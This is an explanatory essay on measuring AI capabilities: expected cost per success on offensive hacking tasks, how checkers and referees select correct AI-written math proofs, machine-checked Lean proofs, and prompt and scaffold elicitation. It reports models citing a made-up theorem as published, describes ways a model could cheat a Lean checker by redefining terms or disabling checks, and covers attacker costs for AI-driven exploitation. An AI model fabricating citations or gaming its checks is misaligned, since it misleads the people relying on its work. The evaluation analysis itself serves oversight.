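At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At these prices, a low success rate may not deter anyone who can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes that evaluators also report the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of attempts divided by the number that succeed.

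Suppose an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p. Let N be the expected number of attempts needed for one success. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the person where they started. So:

N = 1 + (1 − p)N

This gives N = 1/p, and therefore:

expected cost per success = C / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, which assumes that attempts are independent and gives an infinite cost when p is zero. As with pass@k, an evaluator has to calculate it for each task separately. At $1 an attempt, the invented model A, which has a 10% success rate on every task, costs $10 per success on average. Model B costs $1 per success on the tenth of the tasks it can do, and its cost on the others is infinite.

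Irregular gives figures for two of its own tasks. In the first, the model had to exploit a program that used encryption incorrectly. In the second, it had to use a publicly known flaw and move from one computer to others on the network.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost of an attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
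| Moving through a network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

For the first task, a success costs $224 on average, which is $3.81 per attempt divided by a success rate of 0.017. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks this cheap as practically solved. That is reasonable for an attacker who can retry freely, but $224 is only an average. An attacker with exactly that much to spend would have about a 64% chance of succeeding, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance.

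These estimates can also be very uncertain. One success in 24 attempts gives a rate of about 4.2%, close to that of the second task, but is compatible with true rates from about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 an attempt, the expected cost per success could then be from about $190 to $38,000.

Successful attempts cost less than average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts often run to the limit. Irregular allowed up to 100 steps on the first task and 1,000 on the second. The figures for the second task imply that a failed attempt cost about $41.60. On average, 23 failed attempts came before each success. Together they cost about $958, and the successful attempt added $7.

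A report that gave only the $7.15 would make the attack look 135 times cheaper than it was. Anthropic reported both the cost of the successful attempt and the total cost when its model Claude Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The successful attempt cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would work. The other attempts produced several dozen more findings. If each of those counts as a success, the cost per success falls to a few hundred dollars.

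The budget for each attempt also affects the cost per success. If every success on Irregular's second task had cost $7.15 or less, stopping all attempts at $7.15 would have lowered the cost per success from $965 to about $172. If the budget is too low, though, almost no attempts succeed and the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests choosing the budget that gives the lowest cost per success.

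That budget may still be too small to show what the model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If those are rates for a single task, a success takes at most 40 million tokens on average with the smaller budget. With the larger one, the failed attempts alone would take about 117 million tokens per success if each used its full budget. The smaller budget would then be cheaper per success, but an evaluator looking for the highest success rate needs the larger one.

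One of Irregular's objections to its own measure is that prices change, so a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. It recommends that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts beside the dollar figures. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of a correct answer to difficult quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. But a new model doesn't always make success cheaper. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

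Costs also differ between attackers. A skilled group with its own tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while an amateur who cannot reproduce the evaluator's software may pay more. Irregular would add a safety margin to the estimate but does not specify its size.

A failed attempt can also have consequences, such as alerting the defenders. Irregular replies that its measure suits attackers who aim at many systems and lose little when an attempt fails. For a state-backed group with a single well-guarded target, the chance of success within a few attempts matters more. At a success rate of 1.7%, five attempts give only an 8% chance of at least one success, however little they cost.

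### Adding people's wages

These sums cover the model's fees but usually leave out the people who work with it. Let r be the hours a person spends on each attempt, including steering and checking, and let w be the hourly wage. Let F be the cost of set-up effort, and M the number of successes that share it. Then:

expected cost per success = (C + wr) / p + F / M

Failed attempts also take up people's time, so the wages are divided by p along with the model's fees. On Irregular's encryption task, r is close to zero if software can check the result. But if an expert paid $60 an hour had to spend ten minutes on each attempt, the expected cost would rise from $224 to $812, and each success would take nearly ten hours of the expert's time. METR (2026) would also include every other expense, such as the cost of running experiments.

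OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of professional tasks, applies the same reasoning to time. In one of its scenarios, an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it and asks for another if it isn't good enough. If no draft is good enough, the expert does the work alone. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-5. An expert working alone takes 404 minutes, a review takes 109, and the model writes a draft in about 4.5. Graders preferred the model's draft to the expert's work 39% of the time.

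If the expert accepts only those drafts, the expected time is (4.5 + 109) / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. Leaving out the reviewing time would reduce this to under 12 minutes and make the expert appear 35 times as fast. Even if every draft were acceptable, reviewing would limit the expert to about 3.6 times the speed of working alone.

*Counting the Bandages* criticises GDPval for assuming that an expert must redo a failed draft from scratch, when a small correction might be enough. That assumption understates the saving, but GDPval also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which overstates it. The repeated-draft calculation is also optimistic because it applies the 39% average to every task. Tasks on which the first draft failed are more likely to be hard for the model, so the next draft's chance of success is below 39%.

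### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator has to decide how long each attempt may run and how many attempts to make. To set the length, AISI is developing the idea of a "minimum informative budget". The evaluator raises the budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks, so that a low score reflects the model's ability and not an early cut-off.

McFadyen and colleagues used a similar rule to describe their curves, treating a model's results as having levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points. This rule is demanding, because in a test of 100 tasks with five attempts each, two late successes are enough for the curve to count as still rising. A flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit, since time limits or poor summaries of earlier work can also stop it from using more tokens.

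Money largely determines the number of attempts. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, it cost about $40,000 to run 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks for Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. AISI has published a tool called optstop that reduces such costs by ending a test once the result is precise enough.

After each batch of attempts, optstop calculates a range that should contain the true success rate with 97% probability (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). It stops when that range is narrower than a target the evaluator has chosen, such as five percentage points, or when further attempts barely narrow it. It applies these rules to single tasks and to groups of tasks, so it can drop a task with a clear result and continue with the others.

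Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, with about 200 questions or writing tasks and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The scores changed by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and by 2.2 at most. None of the settings involved long agent tasks. The tool would also save less on a test that used fewer attempts to begin with.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a run of failures can look like a precise result. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target. With a target of five points, the range must be narrower than one point. In a simplified calculation that gives every attempt the same chance of success, that takes about 350 failures in a row.

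For a task the model never solves, Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, including the cost of human help. That sum gives a rough lower limit on the cost of a success. Since n failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3/n, the expected cost per success is probably more than a third of the money spent on the attempts. An evaluator who gives up after spending $2 has ruled out only costs below about 67 cents. Irregular's encryption task cost $3.81 an attempt, so 350 failures would cost about $1,330 and rule out costs below about $440. To rule out costs below $10,000, the evaluator would have to spend about $30,000 on that one task without a success.

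## Who picks out the successful answer

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The engineer had something close to that, because the program still crashed after a bad patch. In research mathematics, a wrong proof can look as convincing as a right one, and finding the flaw may take a specialist days.

Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 100 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 proofs, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts all 100 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so 17% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

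If a checker accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. With a perfect checker, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of finding a correct proof. With the checker in the example, the first accepted proof has a 17% chance of being correct, and allowing 10,000 attempts instead of 100 doesn't improve that.

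Most of the accepted proofs would be correct only if this checker accepted fewer than about 1% of the wrong ones. In general, f has to be lower than roughly p, so problems that a model rarely solves need the strictest checking. A second check of each accepted proof would raise the correct share from 17% to 80% if the two checks' mistakes were independent, but it would not help if the checker missed the same plausible false step both times.

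Even a checker this poor saves a lot of selection effort. An expert who reads only the proofs it accepts reads about six for each correct one, instead of 100.

### What checkers cost and what they miss

| Checker | Cost of checking one more answer | Wrong answers it may accept | Right answers it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Almost nothing, once someone has written them | Those that fail only on cases outside the tests | Those in a form the tests don't recognise |
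| Proof assistant | Almost nothing, once someone has written the statement formally | Proofs of a statement that differs from the intended one | Sound arguments that the model cannot write formally |
| Majority vote | The price of the extra attempts | Common mistakes | Rare correct answers |
| Model judge | Model fees | Plausible proofs with a gap | Sound proofs, if the judge is strict |
| Human expert | Hours or days of skilled time | Proofs with errors outside the expert's specialty | Sound proofs that skip too many steps for that reader |

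Automatic tests suit problems whose answer is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that most open problems in mathematics ask for a general proof instead. Even where tests are possible, they can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. HorizonMath, a set of open problems, accepts some formulas because they match a known value to many decimal places, which is evidence but not proof. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another set, removed two problems in July 2026 because the test programs might have missed correct solutions.

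Majority voting picks the answer a model gives most often. It takes little effort and works well when the model is usually right. If only one answer in 100 is right, any mistake the model makes twice will get more votes than the right answer. The answers must also be ones a computer can compare, such as numbers. Two proofs are seldom identical, so evaluators can instead have a model judge the same proof many times and count the verdicts.

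Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares such methods with OSVerify, a checker from his own group's tools. In OSVerify, one model looks for possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. The researchers measured the share of wrong proofs each method could reject while rejecting no more than 5% of the correct ones. They used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability.

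| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from a model judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with further training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that the single judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. On the research problems, the best method accepted about 38% of the wrong proofs. More than a third of the proofs in that set were correct, so about 60% of the accepted proofs would be correct. If only one proof in 100 were correct, under 3% of the accepted proofs would be. To judge how far to trust an accepted proof, we therefore need to know how often the model is right as well as the checker's error rates.

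Stronger judges can also miss the same error repeatedly. Liu and two collaborators had Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra check an early draft of a number theory proof in twelve independent rounds. None found an error, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft. Liu selected this case himself, so it doesn't show how often judges miss errors this way.

The same proof could pass under one grading standard and fail under another, because standards differ on what counts as an error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives the grading rules for two of the sets in the table. On Hard2Verify, a missing nontrivial step is a serious error even if the final answer is correct. On FirstProof-Eval, the same omission is minor if the proof states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and the grader finds no specific reason why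 the route fails.

Human experts also have to decide which answers are successful. According to *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), checking a proof in ordinary prose means reading it, confirming that each cited theorem applies, comparing the claim with the original problem and rewriting the argument clearly. Two careful readers can still disagree. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's proof that four mathematicians accepted and a fifth rejected. The fifth thought it too loose to say that "standard comparison theorems" implied an important step. The five mathematicians never agreed, so the team published a proof from a different run of the model.

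### Tao's complaints about announced results

People also select which problems to report. A company that tries 100 problems and announces the one it solved has left out 99 failures, even if it made only one attempt at each. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list his four complaints.

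Tao's first complaint was about reporting bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of problems tried, nobody can work out a success rate. He also objected that companies often leave out the number of attempts and the computing costs. His third complaint was about human scaffolding, meaning guidance from mathematicians. The people running these projects often know a lot of mathematics, and unpublished prompts may contain their ideas.

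The last complaint is contamination, where some or all of a solution was already in the literature and so perhaps in the model's training data. This is a matter of degree. A model may repeat a published proof, adapt one, or combine known techniques in a way that would count as respectable research from a person. One of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved, number 397, turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. (The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website.)

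Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely try different models on the same problems, so it is hard to know which model was the first that could have solved them. A test with a fixed list of problems, a published budget and no human help resolves every complaint except contamination, which depends on the choice of problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) deals with reporting bias by testing models on a random sample of conjectures.

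### First Proof before and after the organisers took control

The First Proof project has tried both an open challenge and a controlled test. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had found but not published. Anyone could spend a week working on the problems with any AI system.

In the organisers' own trials, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed. An archived copy of an organiser's website contained a proof sketch for another problem, but the models still could not complete the proof.

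OpenAI did better with an unreleased model and a good deal of help, as its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of "a few attempts" by human judgment. The model was still in training, so later attempts came from a more capable version.

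OpenAI first thought that six of its ten proofs were probably correct. Within a week, it had withdrawn its claim for one and said that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Its account omits the number of attempts and the hours of expert help, so readers cannot use it to calculate the success rate per attempt or the effort spent selecting proofs.

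The organisers had no money for grading and relied on an online message board. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that AI systems had collectively solved at least six problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much of the work the mathematicians had done.

The organisers ran the systems themselves in the second round. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further human input. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three specialists read each proof, and all thirty received modest research funding.

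A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a knowledgeable mathematician to make the correction without having it checked again.

| System | Proofs that passed | Model fees | Fees per passing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
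| UCLA Moonshot | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed, since it used the same underlying model as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and did at least as well on every other problem. Technical faults also disrupted Momus.

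Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. This is a kind of pass@4 in which each attempt comes from a different system and the referees check the answers. Only 17 of the 39 proofs passed, so a proof picked at random would have had a 44% chance of being good. Some of the failures would be hard for an outsider to spot. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it held only "almost everywhere", and so skipped the main difficulty. On another, it cited a made-up theorem as published, and that theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove.

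If all thirty referees worked two full days, each proof took about a day and a half of expert time. At $60 an hour, the grading would have cost about $28,800, three times what the models cost. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117 to produce and, at the same average, about $7,400 to grade. The referees also judged the writing and the citations, so grading correctness alone would have cost less. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

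OpenAI's system solved about five problems in each round, with human help in February and without it in June. The problems, the models and the grading all changed between rounds, so the similar scores don't show that the help was worthless. The second round was open only to systems built on publicly available models. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that this rule excluded Google's specialist system Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos.

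Five out of ten is also not a success rate for research problems in general, because the organisers tried every candidate problem on several models beforehand, and none of those models solved any of the ten they kept. Contamination was an issue too, since three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the problem author's published proof of a related theorem, and two of them never cited his paper.

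A third round in October used ten more problems. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888 and that GPT-6 Astra, given one prompt per problem, solved seven for $36. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems, each of which had one attempt at every problem.

The organisers also began giving negative marks for wrong answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. This moves some of the selection effort from the referees to the system. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted five proofs, of which three were correct, and declined the other five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It scored three out of ten,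 compared with GPT-6 Astra's seven, but gave the referees only two wrong proofs to read.

### Three success rates with different denominators

First Proof used problems with known solutions. Three larger efforts on unsolved problems also disclosed how many they had tried:

| Project | Result | Problems tried | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Erdős study | 13 correct answers, 4 of them apparently new | 700 | 1.9% (0.6% for new answers) |
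| FrontierMath Erdős, best model | 2 conjectures settled by machine-checked proof | 68 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | About 4,000 | About 9% |

These percentages do not rank the systems, because both the numerator and the denominator mean something different in each row.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's own model judge accepted 212 of its answers, which mathematicians then read. They reached a clear verdict on 200, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 answered a different one, often because the website or the model had misread a definition.

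Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. In five cases Aletheia identified the published solution, and in four it apparently found its own. The other four answers seemed to be new, although two settled only part of a problem. The first version of the paper listed five new answers and eight old ones, which is why other accounts give different figures. The team at one stage believed nine were new. The count fell because people found earlier solutions, not because the proofs were wrong.

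Nobody read the 488 answers that the model judge rejected, so the 1.9% leaves out any correct proofs among them and is not the rate at which Aletheia writes correct proofs. A better measure of whether to trust the judge is the share of its accepted answers that were technically correct, which was 63 out of 200, or 31.5%. The share that were correct in the sense the mathematicians wanted was 6.5%. The mathematicians examined 212 answers to find four new results, or 53 answers per result, and none of the four would have made a research paper on its own. They spent longer searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant than checking the mathematics.

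FrontierMath Erdős uses a smaller and harder set of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems because a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a proof assistant. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none.

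Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost per success at roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. This is the cost for someone who does not know beforehand which problems the model can solve. The researchers also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. Including the scored run, the model settled one of the two conjectures in all six attempts, at an average cost of about $160, and the other in all four, at about $210. It settled three more conjectures in some of its attempts. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining 63.

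All these attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled. The $10,000 figure is an average over a few problems that the model solves cheaply and many that it may never solve. The cut-off also affected the score. Because of an error in the software's prices, the model spent more than $300 on many attempts, and it disproved a third conjecture for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that result.

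OpenAI's October 2026 release was much larger. Liu reports that the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems tried. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received a single prompt for most of the problems. That limits human steering, but the model could still have made more than one attempt from the same prompt.

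OpenAI answered Tao's first complaint by giving the denominator. The 9% still combines complete solutions with partial progress, on problems of very different difficulty. It also includes manuscripts that nobody had verified, which made up about half of the release. If each of these manuscripts took as much expert time to check as a First Proof submission, checking them all would take more than 500 working days.

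Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The number of known errors depends on how much checking people have done, so these 17 papers don't establish the error rate. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that it examined, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived, so a strict grader could have failed all eleven papers that a mathematician interested in the theorems would have kept.

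### How machine-checked proof reduces selection effort

In FrontierMath Erdős, no mathematician had to read a failed proof, because a program called Comparator checked the 340 attempts that the five models made under the standard rules. Comparator keeps a trusted copy of each conjecture and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement from Lean's standard axioms. It then reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each logical step.

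Comparator also guards against cheating. A model could try to redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the conclusion as an assumption, or switch off part of Lean's checking. Comparator rejects the first two because the definitions or axioms no longer match the permitted ones, and it defeats the third by running the proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

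This shifts most of the human effort from selecting answers to setting up the problems. Someone has to write each conjecture in Lean and confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend, but the same statement can then be used to check every attempt by every model. Volunteers and researchers had already written statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. First Proof, by contrast, has to assemble referees again for each new system.

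The human effort saved grows with the length of the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could referee the proof by reading it, but the statement of the hypothesis is only a few lines long.

A wrong formal statement can undo the benefit. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a formal proof need not address the intended problem. In a contest described in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), evaluators examined four Lean submissions for one conjecture. One was complete and correct, one proved only partial results, and two had major problems and did not state the theorem properly.

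Sometimes a problem's original wording is ambiguous. Another project ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

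Requiring a formal proof can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model may find a sound argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument depends on standard theorems that are not yet in Lean's library. The 3% on FrontierMath Erdős may therefore substantially understate what GPT-6 Astra can do in ordinary mathematical prose, but a human expert would again have to pick out the correct proofs.

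Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or which of its ideas matter. Adamczewski and Bloom thought GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture looked like three different arguments, but they expect a proper judgment to take time. Bloom has written informal explanations of all five solutions, and he regards these explanations as placeholders until other experts have worked through the proofs.

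## Prompt refinement and other work done before the test

A conjecture written in Lean can be reused for every later attempt, and so can a good prompt or a good *scaffold* (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its instructions, runs its commands and manages its memory. People usually do this work before anyone starts counting attempts, so pass@k doesn't include it. A capable model looks weak if they do too little of it, and the score comes out too high if they keep adjusting the prompt to suit the test questions.

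### Developing on one set of tasks and scoring on another

In 2024, METR published an elicitation procedure that guards against both errors. The evaluators start with a model that has had at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. They give it the best scaffold they have, which must at least let it reason in writing, use a command line and handle tasks too long for it to process at once. They may change the prompt, tools and training as often as they like while working on a set of development tasks, then score the model on separate test tasks that they have held back until the end.

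Most of the labour goes into reading failed attempts and deciding what kind of failure each one is:

| Type of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve the model or scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
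| Tradeoff | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it without fitting the fix too closely to these tasks | Leave it, unless the evaluators decided earlier to fix this type everywhere |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Refusals count as spurious failures because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. A tradeoff failure also has an easy fix, but the fix could do harm elsewhere. For example, a model told to check its work less will finish more tasks but make more mistakes. The evaluators stop development when they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major types. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they may also stop after dealing with the five main ones.

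By this standard, the engineer's repair of the crashing program is a development result. She rewrote her prompt three times while looking at a single fault, and she has not yet run the final version on any other fault.

Counting a failed attempt as a success gives evaluators a lot of discretion, so METR wants a written explanation of every remaining failure, which an outsider can compare with the record of the attempt. It also says that evaluators must not lower the total by choosing which attempts to exclude or rerun, since a developer might prefer a low score on a dangerous task. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to find one.

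METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but warned that finding and fixing failures on the test tasks might take a lot of labour. A team that mistakes real failures for spurious ones will also overstate what the model can do. When METR published the procedure, it had not yet used it for a full evaluation or tested experimentally whether failures fall naturally into the three types.

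### How choosing among prompts inflates a score

Held-back tasks matter because an evaluator who picks the prompt with the highest score is selecting partly for luck. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 prompts, each of which gets the right answer half the time, and tries them all on the same 100 questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top prompt will score about 59% on average, although it is no better than the other 19.

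If each prompt has a success rate of p and the evaluator asks q questions:

expected top score ≈ p + m × √(p(1 − p) / q)

Here m is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. For 20 draws, m is about 1.87, which multiplied by 5 points gives a little over 9. With five prompts the top score would be about 56%, and with 200 it would be about 64%. A reader who doesn't know how many prompts the evaluator tried cannot tell how much of the score is due to luck.

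On 100 fresh questions, the chosen prompt will score 50% on average. Its score may still be five points too high or too low, but it is no longer more likely to be too high than too low, because nobody used those questions to choose the prompt.

Real improvements carry over to new questions. Suppose one of the 20 prompts has a success rate of 60% and the others stay at 50%. The better prompt will get the highest score on the development questions only a little more than half the time, because the luckiest of the others will also score about 59%. The top-scoring prompt will average about 62% on the development questions and about 56% on new ones, so about half of its apparent 12-point lead over an ordinary prompt is due to luck.

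Using more development questions reduces both problems. With 1,000 questions, the best of 20 equally good prompts would score only about 53%, and a prompt with a true rate of 60% would almost always score highest.

The calculation treats every question as a coin toss, which is close to the worst case. If the model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation falls to 3 points and the top score to about 56%.

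Test questions become development questions, and lose value as a test, when an evaluator sees a disappointing score, revises the prompt and tests it again on the same questions.

### What better prompts and scaffolds have gained

In 2024, METR measured the effect of elicitation using versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The 195 tasks, none of which METR had used to develop its agents, included building a simple web server, repairing faults on a computer and answering questions that required web searches. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, and the June 2023 version solved about 30%. The gain, 26 percentage points before rounding, was comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

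METR's staff then added better prompts and tools for browsing and editing files. In their most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. These changes raised the success rate by eight points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The experiment suggested that a small outside team could not easily improve a model much once its developer had trained it well. But METR could train the model only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it left many obvious techniques untried. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, so the 26-point figure may be too high. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so extra software can easily make performance worse.

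Later results vary widely. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffolds for the same model on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small updates account for some of the gap. In one extreme case, three submissions with the same scaffold and model names, made on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

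Scaffolds can still make a large difference for strong models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a much smaller difference for Opus 4.5 on an easier benchmark, 76.8% with one scaffold and 77.6% with another, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. These results do not establish that scaffolds matter less for stronger models, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to improve, and two scaffolds are a small sample.

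METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for Claude Code over a very simple scaffold that lets the model act, see the result and act again. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's Codex gave GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. Both commercial products are designed for a user who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended its work in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

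Sometimes the scaffold mainly changes how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three open models in three scaffolds. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. An evaluator who tests only one scaffold would not know whether a model's token use depends on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing several scaffolds when the aim is to measure the model itself, because changing the scaffold changes how the models rank on some benchmarks.

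Some of the gains need very little skill. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) tested agents that exploit software flaws and found that they achieved more when the software running them made them continue after they had stopped, though the gains shrank as the attempts went on. METR's procedure would treat giving up with tokens left as a spurious failure, and an attacker could make an agent continue without knowing anything about software flaws.

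### Replacing human hours with automatic search

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) points out that refining prompts by hand for every model and task takes too long to do systematically. Researchers increasingly use another model to refine them. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that ten rounds of automatic revision raised a coding agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex, which people designed.

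*AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) gave coding agents a budget of $5 to $25 to improve a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The agents could run the model on example tasks with known answers and change its prompts, tools and code. The next table compares their results on held-back tasks with an earlier study's results for a human-written *skill* (a folder of instructions and scripts). The two studies measured different starting scores, so the table gives both.

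| Benchmark | Task | With a human-written skill | After automatic improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
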